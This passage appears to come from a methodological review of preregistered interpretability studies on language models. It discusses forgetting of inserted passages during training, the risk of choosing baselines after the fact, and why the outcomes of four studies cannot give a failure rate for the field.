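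The result in the paper's title is exploratory. Fifty steps after the insertion, the runs that had seen the made-up passage predicted it better than those that had seen the true one, by 0.039 nats (the unit of loss) per token. The runs that had seen the true passage had an advantage of 0.044 on that passage. Each advantage appeared in all eight seeds, but neither was detectable at the end of training. For the made-up passage, this is good evidence of forgetting, because the study would probably have detected an effect of the original size. The evidence is much weaker for the true passage, because the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 0.079, nearly twice the original effect. The advantage on that passage may have faded or persisted.

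Choosing a different baseline afterwards could have reversed this conclusion. If Speck and Shepard had compared each run with its twin at the end of training, the largest effect would have been an improvement of 0.052 nats, again in all eight seeds and significant after Holm's correction. That would have looked like a lasting memory of a single example, but the improvement was on a passage those runs had never seen. They attribute it to a drift that all the altered runs share. Reporting only the twin comparisons for passages a run had seen would have left out this evidence against the memory interpretation.

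### Why these outcomes don't give a failure rate

Of the 34 predictions that Li and Sreedhar could score, 12 (35%) failed. Many of the 34 concern the same runs, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The other studies' results can't be scored on the same scale. Richards had one main prediction, which failed. Two of Modgil's three studies were partly supported, and none was fully supported. Speck and Shepard didn't predict a direction, and *Lagged Coupling* left Xun's registered questions unanswered. A combined total would mainly describe Li and Sreedhar's study, because it would supply most of the predictions.

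The failed predictions also differ in how informative they are. The failure to restore the pronoun rule counts against the idea that frequency alone decides what a model keeps, and the early dose ruled out one obvious alternative explanation for that failure. Richards's reversal contradicts the original idea but leaves at least half a dozen explanations open, which the next experiment has to separate. We learn almost nothing about Pythia-70M from its miss of 0.008, because a slightly different threshold would have made it a success.

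All of this comes from the authors' own records. Each paper has one or two authors. Li and Sreedhar's is a workshop paper and the others are preprints. The plans are in repositories that the authors control, where commit dates can be changed. All four papers say that their code and registrations are public, so outsiders should be able to check those.

Four studies are too few to estimate the field's failure rate precisely, even if they are picked at random. If two of the four had failed, the 95% interval for the rate would run from 7% to 93%. These four weren't a random sample, because the researchers chose whether to register, how bold to make their predictions and whether to publish. People who register may be unusually willing to report failures, which would make the rate look too high. Others may have registered a plan, got a disappointing result and never written it up, which would make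 it look too low. To estimate the rate, someone would have to take every interpretability plan registered over some period and find out what happened to each, including those that never became papers.
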